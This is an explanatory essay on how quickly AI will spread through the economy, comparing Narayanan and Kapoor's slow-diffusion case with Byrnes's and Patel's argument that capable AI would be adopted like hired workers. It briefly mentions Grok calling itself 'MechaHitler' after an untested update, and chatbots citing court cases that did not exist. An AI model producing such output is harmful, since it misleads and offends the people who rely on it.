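People in medicine often say that research takes 17 years to reach practice. The usual source is a 2000 article by Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) found in *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?* that 77 of the 135 recent papers they examined that cited the article did so for the 17-year figure.

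The number is much less reliable than its popularity suggests. Balas and Boren reached it by adding up delays from studies of separate stages, such as the time from submitting a paper to publishing it. In their own analysis of nine areas of medicine, use of a proven finding grew by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year. Dividing 50 by 3.2 gives their estimate of 15.6 years for a finding to be used in half of eligible cases. This assumes that adoption grows in a straight line, when it usually follows an S-curve.

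Other studies arrived at 17 years, but *How long does biomedical research take?* notes that they measured different, overlapping parts of the process. One traced advances in newborn care back through earlier papers, while another followed drugs from discovery to sale. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on medical research lags and found only one that measured the time until doctors put the research into practice. It also calculated that allowing for the range in just one of the studies behind Balas and Boren's estimate changes their total to between 17 and 23 years.

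An average also hides large differences between treatments. Morris and colleagues describe how clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks became a standard recommendation six years after a review supported them. Meanwhile, doctors widely gave heart-attack patients lidocaine as a preventive for 25 years without evidence that it worked. Fast adoption therefore doesn't always mean an idea is good, and some delay protects patients. Thomson and colleagues cite the use of ivermectin against COVID-19 as a more recent warning.

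Urgency can shorten the time between research and use. In June 2020, *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* asked whether a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. Regulators authorized the first widely used vaccines that December, although the research behind them had begun long before the pandemic.

Scientists can also be slow to take up each other's ideas. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, 2019) compares the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leading scientists lived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the field, while other scientists published about 8% more. Papers by these outsiders were unusually likely to become highly cited. The timing of an early death has little to do with the state of a field, so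 the comparison is good evidence that leading scientists had been keeping outsiders away, even if they did not intend to.

A field can also produce more ideas than its members can read. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it published about 100,000. They argue that overwhelmed readers fall back on well-known papers, which makes it harder for new ideas to gain attention. Citations are an imperfect measure of influence, and fields change in other ways as they grow, but the pattern suggests that producing more research will not make each discovery spread faster.

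### Anesthesia and antisepsis

Two nineteenth-century medical advances spread at very different speeds. Gawande (2013) recounts in *Slow Ideas* how the dentist William Morton demonstrated anesthesia in a Boston hospital in October 1846. A surgeon published a report that November, and by mid-December surgeons in Paris and London were using ether. By the following June, surgeons in most regions of the world were using anesthesia.

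In 1867, the surgeon Joseph Lister published results showing that carbolic acid greatly reduced infections and deaths after surgery. Infection was then the biggest killer of surgical patients, yet twenty years later, surgeons at the hospital where Morton had given his demonstration still washed their hands only casually and operated in coats stiff with old blood. Lister's methods took about a generation to become routine.

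Gawande gives two reasons why anesthesia spread faster than Lister's antiseptic method. Pain was visible and immediate, while germs were invisible and infections came later. Anesthesia also made the surgeon's own work easier, since surgeons no longer had to cut at top speed while attendants held down a screaming patient, whereas Lister's method required them to work in a spray of acid that burned their hands. Gawande rejects several other explanations. Surgeons had a financial reason to adopt both, since patients would pay for painless operations and for better odds of survival. Both ideas sounded strange at first. Anesthesia was no easier to use, because doctors had to obtain ether, build an inhaler and get the dose right.

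A visible benefit can speed adoption because people need fewer trials to recognize it. One silent patient was enough to convince a surgeon that ether worked. By contrast, if antisepsis cut the death rate among a surgeon's patients from 40% to 20%, the surgeon would need to treat about 80 patients with it and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by modern statistical standards. An immediate benefit makes each trial shorter, so people can learn in an afternoon whether something works, while a corn farmer has to wait a season. And when adopters feel the benefit themselves, they have a reason to run the trial and keep going. The cutters in Sialkot lacked that reason until someone paid them.

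Information alone may not be enough when these conditions are missing. Gawande visited a hospital in northern India where a nurse had not placed a newborn against its mother's skin, a free method that cuts deaths among small or premature babies by a third. The nurse had learned about it in a class and offered it, but the mother said she was too cold. The baby looked fine, and any harm from a slightly low temperature would appear only after the family had gone home.

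Gawande compared two inventions whose fates he already knew, so his comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments in India and Pakistan. The conditions also apply only once there is a version that works where people need it. Corn farmers could see the benefit of hybrids within a season and kept the profit, but those in Alabama still had to wait for breeders to develop a suitable strain.

If the same conditions hold for AI, some uses will spread much faster than others. A programmer who asks a model for a short piece of code can often test it within minutes and saves their own time. A hospital that uses AI to catch missed diagnoses may need months and many patients to learn whether fewer people are dying, and most of the benefit goes to the patients. A company that reorganizes its work around AI is more like the hospital, because it pays up front, may wait years for the gains, and then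 has to share them with competitors who copy what worked.

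## The case that AI's effects will take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor think that most of AI's economic value depends on organizations rearranging their work around it, and that better models can do little to speed this up. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. Their argument has five steps:

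1. AI affects the economy only when people use it. A new method changes nothing while it stays in a laboratory.
2. Before people can make full use of a method, someone has to build applications with it, and organizations have to change how they work.
3. Building applications and changing organizations each have their own speed limits.
4. Better AI does not remove most of these limits, because they lie outside the AI.
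5. So even arbitrarily fast progress in AI methods would not have sudden economic effects.

Much of the dispute is about the fourth step, which Narayanan and Kapoor spelled out in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Suppose it takes two years to develop a new method, five to build good products with it and twenty for organizations to adapt. Making the research instantaneous would shorten the total from 27 years to 25. But if better AI also halved the time for products and adaptation, the total would fall to 12.5 years.

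Narayanan and Kapoor also think automation keeps changing what counts as valuable work. When a machine takes over a task, it becomes cheap, and people turn to work that machines cannot yet do, some of which does not exist today. They therefore doubt that AI will automate a large part of the economy at any one moment, and expect its effects to reach different industries at different times.

### Safety and the boldest adopters

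Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI adoption is already very slow in fields such as medicine and criminal justice because mistakes there can ruin lives. They had earlier helped compile a list of about 50 machine learning tools used to make decisions about people by predicting, for example, whether a defendant will commit another crime or a child will be maltreated. Most of the tools relied on decades-old statistical methods, usually a regression on a few hand-picked variables. Newer methods were rare, and none of the tools used transformers, the design behind modern language models. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, since complex models are harder to understand and developers cannot easily test them for every situation they will encounter.

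Their main example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by Epic, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. This was very informative in old records because it showed that a doctor already suspected an infection, but it was useless for warning a doctor who didn't suspect one.

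The Epic case gives hospitals good reason to be cautious, but it is weaker evidence that they are cautious, because they were using the tool before the error came to light. The list of 50 tools also has another possible explanation. If a person's future is inherently hard to predict, a complex model may do little better than a simple regression, and an agency would have no reason to switch.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones will set the pace. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay the vendor, connect the tool to its records and train its staff, whereas a doctor who wants advice from a chatbot can just open one. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Scott Alexander,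 a doctor and blogger, reports that colleagues often type in a treatment plan and ask whether they have missed anything. Lawyers have used chatbots in much the same way, and courts have found some of them citing cases that did not exist.

The AI Futures Project thinks this happened because a chatbot is general and somewhat like a person, so a lawyer can use it much as they would use a paralegal. People have also kept using chatbots despite the risk of errors. In 2025, an untested update led Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler" for several hours. After its owner briefly took it down, millions of people went back to asking it factual questions.

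In the AI as Normal Technology guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can use AI casually without reorganizing their work. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Even an unreliable AI can be useful for catching errors this way. The doctor still makes the decision and remains liable for it, and the hospital keeps the same staff, procedures and equipment.

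This reply works well for hospitals as institutions but less well for individual decisions. A bold adopter can force others to follow only by taking their customers or staff, which can be slow. Badly run Indian textile mills, for example, stayed open for years. On individual decisions, the AI Futures Project points out that hours of use can be a poor measure of importance, since a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. Its forecast also depends mostly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, which can adopt AI before the average hospital does.

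### Learning on the job

Outside high-stakes fields, developers still have to find out what an application needs to do. Much of the knowledge in an organization is tacit, meaning that no one has written it down. An experienced insurance claims handler may know which repair shops exaggerate their bills and which complaints a manager will want to see, but a model cannot learn this from the company's manuals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to learn such things by trying a product, seeing where it fails and improving it. They think this must happen separately in each industry, and sometimes in each company, partly because companies and regulators limit the sharing of sensitive data.

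Driverless cars are their main example of how slow this can be. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while cars needed more than two decades of gradually expanding road tests. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from how much experience the AI needed to learn each lesson. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could shorten the process greatly. This reply is strong where experience is the constraint, but even an efficient AI couldn't learn a company's unwritten knowledge until someone gave it access.

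Sometimes the necessary knowledge does not exist yet. To learn whether a drug or an economic policy works, someone usually has to try it on people. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies will not, and should not, let AI developers quickly multiply such experiments. The AI Futures Project expects AI to learn more from the evidence already available, as good social scientists do, and notes that ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of conversations a day. But more observation does not always reveal cause and effect. Before the Indian mill experiment, economists had plenty of data on well-run and badly run companies, but they still needed random assignment to show that better management raised productivity.

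### Capability without reliability

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what an AI agent can do from what it does reliably. An agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as booking a trip. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of 100 different tasks, but the first always succeeds on the same 70 and fails on the same 30, while the second has a 30% chance of failing on any task. A company could give the consistent agent its 70 tasks and leave the rest to people, but someone would have to check everything the erratic agent did. If each agent did every task ten times, the consistent one would complete 70 tasks without a failure, and the erratic one would complete only about three (0.7¹⁰ is 2.8%).

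In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that none of the agent benchmarks his team had examined distinguished reliability from accuracy. The team therefore measured reliability by testing whether agents give consistent results, cope with small changes in their environment, detect their own failures, and avoid doing serious damage. Across models that three leading companies had released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

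*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that over 24 months of model development, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and barely at all on GAIA, a test for general assistants. Larger models were usually better at judging their own accuracy and coping with changes, but were often less consistent than smaller ones. These results are good evidence that an accuracy score can exaggerate how much work a company can safely hand over to an AI agent, but they predate the models released in the second half of 2026, so they cannot show how large the exaggeration is now.

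The reliability gap is also hard to reconcile with the larger argument. Narayanan lists it among barriers that AI companies will not overcome in the laboratory, along with regulation, tacit knowledge and the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems. But reliability depends partly on the model, and companies can train for it. If unreliability is the main barrier to adoption, a better model could remove much of the delay, contrary to the fourth step of the argument.

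### Slow sectors and human bottlenecks

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, is optimistic about what AI will be able to do but expects its economic effects to be gradual. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) starts from the Baumol-Bowen cost disease, the tendency of industries with slow productivity growth to take up a growing share of the economy. A teacher cannot teach many more children than in 1950, but schools have to pay enough to compete with industries whose workers have become more productive. Schooling therefore becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods and takes up a larger share of people's income.

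Cowen argues that much of American output already comes from inefficient sectors that the government runs or subsidizes, and that these will be slow to use AI well. To persuade someone who works in AI, he offered to have them sit in on a university faculty senate meeting.

A rough calculation shows how this limits growth. Suppose productivity grows by 6% a year in industries that adopt AI quickly and by 1% in the rest. If the fast adopters account for half of spending, the overall rate is 3.5%. As their products get cheaper, their share of spending might fall to 30%, which would lower the overall rate to 2.5%. At a 20% share, the rate would be 2%. AI can therefore keep improving the fast industries while adding less and less to overall growth. The calculation assumes that the slow industries stay slow. If AI could do much of the work of teachers and administrators, and schools allowed this,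 productivity in schools would rise too.

Cowen's other main argument is that the remaining human steps matter more as AI gets better. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the rate of approval will determine how many reach patients. In some teams, the worst performer determines the result. Economists call this the O-ring model, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Cowen expects people to be the worst performers in many teams that include AI, which would waste much of the AI's extra intelligence. Cowen also named energy, data and slow institutions as possible constraints in an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025). The argument is strongest for teams that have to keep their human members, but it does not explain why every team would have to.

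Cowen guesses that AI will raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point. Part of the reason is that American growth has rarely strayed far from 2% a year, even as technology changed completely. Cowen admits to having no good explanation for this stability. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a later talk in which Cowen still expected growth to rise from about 2% to about 2.5%.

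Other economists who expect long lags are much more optimistic about growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. After 15 years, an economy growing at 2.5% a year would be about 8% larger than one growing at 2%, while one growing at 4.5% would be 44% larger.

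The argument that slow deployment will delay AI's effects predates ChatGPT. In 2021 Matthew Barnett, who later worked at the research group Epoch AI, argued that transformative AI was a long way off because most technologies take decades to have a wide impact after their invention, people tend to overestimate how general new AI methods are, and regulation would slow AI down, as it had nuclear power. He found it hard to see transformative developments arriving within 50 years.

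One critic replied that the same reasons would apply to almost any technology, including smartphones, and did not justify the figure of 50 years. Someone could have made the same argument 40 years earlier, which would have left only ten years to go. Barnett's forecast has since become much shorter. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett's median estimate for when American economic growth would exceed 5% a year was between 2035 and 2040. Because this is a forecast of impact, Barnett can no longer expect the deployment lag alone to last several decades.

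### How the argument has changed since 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main conclusion. The September 2025 AI as Normal Technology guide added an example of people not using a tool they already had. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a case of a company doing the patient work of building a better product. It also shows that one software update can sometimes remove a delay that seems to come from human habits.

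Programming has been a larger test. Narayanan had predicted that even AI able to do every well-defined task in most office jobs would not cause a sudden change, because people would still do the work between those tasks. In a 2026 note, he argued that this prediction was holding true in software. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need software engineers. They release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained.

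In the July keynote, Narayanan said that coding and debugging make up only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. On that estimate, making coding ten times faster would let a team do 1.43 times as much work, and even instant coding would raise that only to 1.5 times.

The same example counts against another part of the case, because it suggests that work habits can change in months, even when the remaining human work still limits output. The teams that now leave nearly all their coding to AI reached that point within about a year. Other professions may take longer, since programmers can check results quickly and often enjoy new tools.

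Narayanan and Kapoor have become more cautious about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human help. In their original essay, they argued that the case for slow impact would hold despite any speedup in AI methods. In a footnote to the 2025 guide, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. By July 2026 Narayanan was defending the framework as correct "unless and until" self-improvement or something else caused a sharp break with the past. This is a substantial qualification, because the fourth step of the argument implies that even very rapid improvement should leave most of the limits in place.

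Narayanan still doubts that self-improvement would lead directly to human-like AI, partly because creativity is hard to test and so hard to train. That doubt has become harder to maintain since AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, although mathematical proofs can be checked, and Narayanan expects AI to do best on checkable tasks.

The forecast has become slightly more definite. Narayanan now expects the economic transformation to take "a couple of decades", and thinks today's models could produce much of it if organizations and laws adapted. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a nonprofit that will study these bottlenecks and how to reform them. The three researchers also plan to keep testing whether AI can do open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.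 If the reforms succeed, the delay could be shorter than it was for earlier technologies, so the forecast partly depends on what governments and companies do.

The case for decades was not meant to cover misuse of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organizational adoption. Their expectations about misuse depend on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, so a serious AI-assisted cyberattack would be weak evidence of how soon AI will transform offices and hospitals.

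### What would count against it

Better models alone would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Some readers became more sympathetic to it after the disappointing release of GPT-5. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they had misunderstood the view, and added that a breakthrough should not make anyone more skeptical of it. Their view is also hard to test because they decline to describe the world in 2035 or 2045. They said that 2027 would look much like 2025, but many of their opponents could accept that too.

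According to a comment on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan described a more demanding test to Asterisk, saying that a fairly general personal assistant that worked without special setup in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his forecast. That period is nearly over. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues accepted that agents can now work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help. But Narayanan's forecast has changed little, because agents are still not reliable enough to work alone where mistakes have serious consequences.

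In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They gave no date and did not say how large a margin would count as meaningful. An AI that raised more money for charity than human fundraisers would not disprove the second prediction, because people often give willingly. If both predictions clearly failed, that would mainly undermine the claim that people with good tools are already close to the limits of performance, because the predictions concern ability rather than the speed of adoption.

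A better test comes from the keynote, in which Narayanan said that an agent can, for now, have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and running without human supervision. Routine use of agents with all three would show that the reliability gap had closed. The strongest evidence against the whole argument would be if many ordinary organizations handed entire processes to such agents within a year or two of a better model's release, without a long redesign. If hospitals in several countries did this with diagnosis and treatment by 2030, and patients did at least as well as before, it would be very hard to argue that better AI leaves the main barriers in place.

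## The case that sufficiently capable AI would spread quickly

In reply to Barnett's argument that deployment would take decades, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that adopting very capable AI should be compared to hiring a person, which organizations do without a long redesign. A skilled and enterprising immigrant can find a job in a new country within weeks, without anyone reorganizing the economy around them, and Byrnes argues that an AI with the same abilities could do the same. Electricity would then be a poor guide to how fast AI would spread, because factory owners had to work out for themselves where the motors should go.

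### AI that installs itself

A new technology normally needs people who know how to use it and people who decide to use it, but Byrnes thinks sufficiently capable AI would need neither. It could take an existing job and learn whatever it didn't already know as a new employee does, so nobody would have to train to use it. It could also start companies, sell products and invest the profits, so its spread would not depend on managers deciding to adopt it.

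One of these claims can be true without the other. A hospital director might agree that an AI doctor would be easy to take on, yet doubt that AI could open a rival hospital. If AI is easy to adopt but can't run a rival, a cautious director can still delay adoption for years. The director's caution matters less if AI can do both.

Both claims assume very capable AI. *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (Byrnes, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can found and run companies, do research, learn new skills and operate unfamiliar robots after very little practice. That is a higher bar than doing 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Byrnes says that no such AI exists, and that a language model asked to found a company and run it for years would fail. He also thinks the arrival of such AI could end very badly for people.

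*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) predicts that language models will never reach this level and that a different kind of AI will, "probably" in 5 to 25 years. So the argument is little help in predicting how quickly firms will adopt the AI of 2026.

The same essay compares three expectations about who will adapt AI to a new use, such as industrial design. Economists tend to expect people to do this work, and many AI researchers expect other AIs to do it eventually. Byrnes expects that nobody will have to, just as people can start learning industrial design without a research project to adapt their brains. Eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and it lets them learn new tasks quickly. For example, a person controlling a new remote-operated robot gets much better within a few hours.

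Even if Byrnes is wrong about this, AIs that install other AIs could shorten the lag considerably. Suppose that connecting AI to an insurer's claims department takes 10,000 hours of engineering, plus three months of security reviews and trials on live claims. Five engineers each working 2,000 hours a year would finish the project in 15 months. A hundred AI engineers working around the clock could do the engineering almost ninety times faster, in about four days, but the whole project would still take just over three months, making it only about five times faster. Byrnes's argument holds only if waiting for reviews and trials is a small part of the project, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to be most of it.

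### Patel's version

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) took up the immigrant argument and added reasons why AI would be easier to hire than a person. He wrote that an AI worker could read all of a firm's messages and shared files in minutes and absorb whatever the firm's other AI workers had already learned.

Hiring people is risky because employers struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive. Economists call a market with this problem a lemons market, after used cars with hidden faults. A firm that liked one AI worker could avoid the problem by running more copies of it. If three in ten human hires disappoint, a firm that needs ten good people has to hire about 14. With AI, it could test one worker and, if it did well, copy it nine times.

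Patel's comparison leaves out a drawback of copying. Ten copies might all make the same mistake in the same week, which is unlikely with ten people because they have different weaknesses. A trial also reveals little about an erratic agent. One that fails 30% of the time, at random, has about a one in three chance of completing three test tasks perfectly. The advantage of copying therefore depends on reliability, which Narayanan's team found to be improving slowly.

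Patel used the argument to conclude that the AI models of 2025 lacked abilities needed to do employees' work. People often explained AI's limited use outside programming by saying that technology takes a long time to diffuse, which Patel called "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. Patel reasoned that firms hire people all the time, so they would already be buying AI labor on a huge scale if AI could do what employees do. AI companies' revenue suggested that they were not.

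The main ability Patel thought AI lacked was learning on the job. He described a dinner at which a biologist doubted that AI could do her work, which included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model for that. But the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist has many other small tasks that change from day to day. Building a separate training program for each task would cost more than it saved, whereas a human assistant can learn them all from a few corrections.

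Patel's position is unusual in combining a longer capability timeline than many AI researchers had with an expectation of fast adoption. The small impact of AI so far could mean that capable AI is already here but spreads slowly, or that it would spread quickly but is still some way off. Patel chose the second explanation. In December 2025 Patel expected AI able to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely in "the next decade or two", and human-level learning on the job in perhaps 5 to 10 years. Patel expected such AI to spread "incredibly quickly" once it arrived.

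The two explanations are compatible, since a model can lack important abilities and still be underused. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), a reply to an earlier version of Patel's argument, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that even if AI stopped improving, people would get far more out of it over time by building work around what it does well, instead of giving up because it doesn't fit a job designed for a person. This resembles the history of the electric motor. His view also suggests that the immigrant argument applies only to AI above some level of ability, and that AI below that level spreads like an ordinary tool.

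AI will probably spend some time just short of being sufficiently capable, which could help it spread later. Firms that use a nearly capable model will already have given it access to their files, decided who checks its work and bought the necessary insurance. A fully capable model could then replace it, and much of the adoption lag would already have passed.

### What Patel changed in November 2026

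Patel's timeline has since become much shorter. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027.

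Progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research suits such models even better, because mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, while AI companies mainly want methods that measurably improve their models and don't much mind if nobody understands why they work.

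This reverses one part of the December essay. Some researchers had told Patel that AI could skip the slow search for better learning methods because companies would first build an automated AI researcher to find them. Patel had called this "super implausible" because the automated researcher would itself lack a child's basic learning ability. He now thinks such a system could still find the missing methods, because AI researchers can measure whether a new method works.

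Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still holds that models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but "can't be my video editor". His revision is therefore about when and how AI will become capable, and it gives no reason to expect a longer lag afterwards. If the December argument about hiring is right, the economic impact will come earlier by about as many years as capable AI does.

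The new date is uncertain. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published two weeks later, Daniel Kokotajlo gave better than even odds that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put the chance at around 20% and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. The immigrant argument is compatible with either forecast.

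### How well the comparison holds

An estimate of "weeks" is optimistic even for people. *Earnings Gap Dynamics Between Highly Educated Immigrants and US-Born counterparts* reports that immigrants in American computing jobs earned 5% more than natives after one year. This is good evidence that employers can quickly recognize a newcomer's value, but employers and the visa system had already selected these people. Across occupations, earnings also differed by legal status, with immigrants who entered on permanent visas earning more than natives for at least 15 years and those on temporary work visas earning about the same.

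Starting a company can be harder than getting a job. Immigrants own businesses at higher rates than natives, according to IZA World of Labor, a research service on labor economics. Yet the Economic Innovation Group's *Exceptional by Design* (2025) reports that American visa rules make entrepreneurship "prohibitively difficult" for skilled immigrants and that simple paperwork can take years. Immigrants with the necessary skills may therefore still have to wait for permission. AI needs no visa, but it may need other kinds of permission, and Byrnes's comparison does not show that it will get them faster.

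Employees can also sign contracts, lose their licenses or go to prison, which gives other people reasons to trust them that don't apply to an AI. One commenter on Patel's earlier essay thought the risk of fines and jail would keep people from letting AI do their taxes. Mowshowitz replied that human accountants make mistakes all the time, and that his own, at a prestigious firm, once forgot to include city tax. If AI makes fewer mistakes, its customers face fewer penalties. A company can also take legal responsibility for its AI, as it already does for much of what its employees do.

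This answer works well where money can repair the damage. An insurer can estimate the cost of bad tax returns, for example, after seeing a few thousand of them. It works less well for surgery or criminal sentencing, where people may want a particular person to be accountable for the decision regardless of the average error rate.

Employers also have to recognize that the AI is capable. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded, but there may be no equally clear moment when AGI arrives. Employers judge immigrants by degrees, references and earlier jobs, and they know roughly what a good reference means. Benchmark scores have been a much less reliable guide. A firm can test the AI directly in a trial, which should cost less than hiring a person for a month. But a month's trial won't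 show much about how well the AI does work whose results take years to appear.

The comparison with immigrants is weakest on scale. A firm of 100 that hires one immigrant still has 99 other employees who can explain how things work and catch the newcomer's mistakes. If it replaced all 100 at once, nobody would be left to do this. It could instead run AI alongside its staff for some months and let every copy learn from them, which people cannot do as easily. Adoption would then take months, or perhaps a year or two, instead of weeks, but still far less time than electricity took.

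Using AI only to fill existing jobs would be like using a single motor to turn the old shafts at Taftville, because the larger gains would come later, when firms rearranged work around the technology. But wages are a much larger share of costs in most offices than fuel was in a factory. A firm that replaced much of its payroll with cheaper AI would save noticeably in its first year, even if it changed nothing else.

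### New firms and scarce chips

Some firms will refuse to use AI however well it works, but the usual argument is that competitors will take their customers. A commenter on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* suggested that growing bureaucracy could slow the production of AI. Byrnes replied that if one firm became bloated, several others would make the same product with less bureaucracy and undercut it.

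History only partly supports the case for rapid adoption. Badly run Indian textile mills stayed open because the better ones lacked the management time to expand. AI-run firms might not have that limit, because if AI can manage one mill well, the owner can copy the manager as well as the workers. This is the best reason to think that competition would displace badly run firms faster than it did among the mills, though a new firm would still need buildings, machines and customers.

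The answer is weakest where newcomers need permission to compete. An online bookkeeping service can open in a day, but a bank or hospital needs licenses, and existing firms can lobby regulators to withhold them. Byrnes doubts that patents and similar legal barriers will hold internationally when so much is at stake. A country that admitted AI-run firms would put pressure on other countries' producers of traded goods and software, but much less on their hospitals, whose patients mostly live nearby.

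The commenter who raised bureaucracy also pointed out that chips and electricity could run short. Byrnes answered that engineers, or AIs, would design around any shortage. Brains achieve human intelligence with sugar, water and oxygen, so AI does not fundamentally need rare materials, and there is plenty of land for solar panels. This is a sound argument that the shortage can end, but it is much less informative about how long that would take. The commenter noted that a large redesign involves many steps that have to happen in order.

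A shortage of chips could delay adoption even if every employer wanted to use AI. Suppose the first fully capable AI arrives when there are enough chips to run 20 million AI workers, and there are a billion office workers in the world. AI could do at most 2% of their work. If capacity doubled every year, it would take between five and six years to cover all of it. Faster chips or more efficient models would shorten the wait. Byrnes guesses that human-level AI will eventually need only about one gaming graphics card, which would nearly eliminate the shortage, but his guess rests largely on his own views of how the brain computes.

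Other uses would compete for the same chips. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in August 2026 that about a third of the computing capacity coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies need some of it to train new models, which leaves less for customers.

*We Won't Be Missed*, by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, works out what scarce computing capacity would mean for wages if AI could do all economically relevant work. Each worker's wage would approach the value of the computing capacity needed to replace them. As Fortune (2026) explains, computing would therefore go first to the work that matters most for growth, such as producing energy, and people would keep some of the rest. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Discussion* of the paper, wages adjust smoothly if computing capacity limits adoption and abruptly if AI's abilities do.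 So if computing capacity is the limit, even AI that any firm could install in a day might change the job market gradually.

### An accountant that may not sign

Suppose an AI can do all of an accountant's work, but the law allows only a licensed person to sign an audit. Much of the profession's work needs no such signature, so firms could hand over bookkeeping and internal reports as soon as they trusted the AI, and small businesses could let it prepare their taxes. In mid-2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to do taxes as well as a human accountant by 2028.

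The rule's effect on audits depends on what the signer has to do. Suppose an audit takes 950 hours of staff time at $60 an hour and 50 hours of a partner's time at $200 an hour, for a total of $67,000, and AI replaces the staff for $5,000 in computing.

| | Partner's hours per audit | Cost per audit | Audits a partner can sign in 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the work | 50 | $67,000 | 40 |
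| AI replaces staff, partner's role unchanged | 50 | $15,000 | 40 |
| AI replaces staff, partner must recheck much of its work | 300 | $65,000 | 6 or 7 |

A rule that partners must sign the work could allow near-total automation or almost none, depending on how much of the AI's work regulators want partners to recheck. If the partner's role stays the same, AI takes over 95% of the hours without any change in the law. A new firm with ten partners and no junior staff could then charge less than half the old price and still make a good profit. If regulators want partners to recheck much of the AI's work, the saving almost disappears, and the country needs about six times as many partners.

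Even under the lighter rule, the new firm might grow slowly. Companies buy audits partly because lenders and investors recognize the auditor's name, and a bad audit may not be discovered until the company collapses years later. Regulators would also reasonably worry that if copies of the same model kept a company's books and audited them, they could make a mistake in one job and miss it in the other. *Import AI 447* (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, describes a paper that expects AI to move through the economy extremely quickly and calls for new infrastructure to verify what it does. Auditing would be one of the first fields to need such infrastructure.

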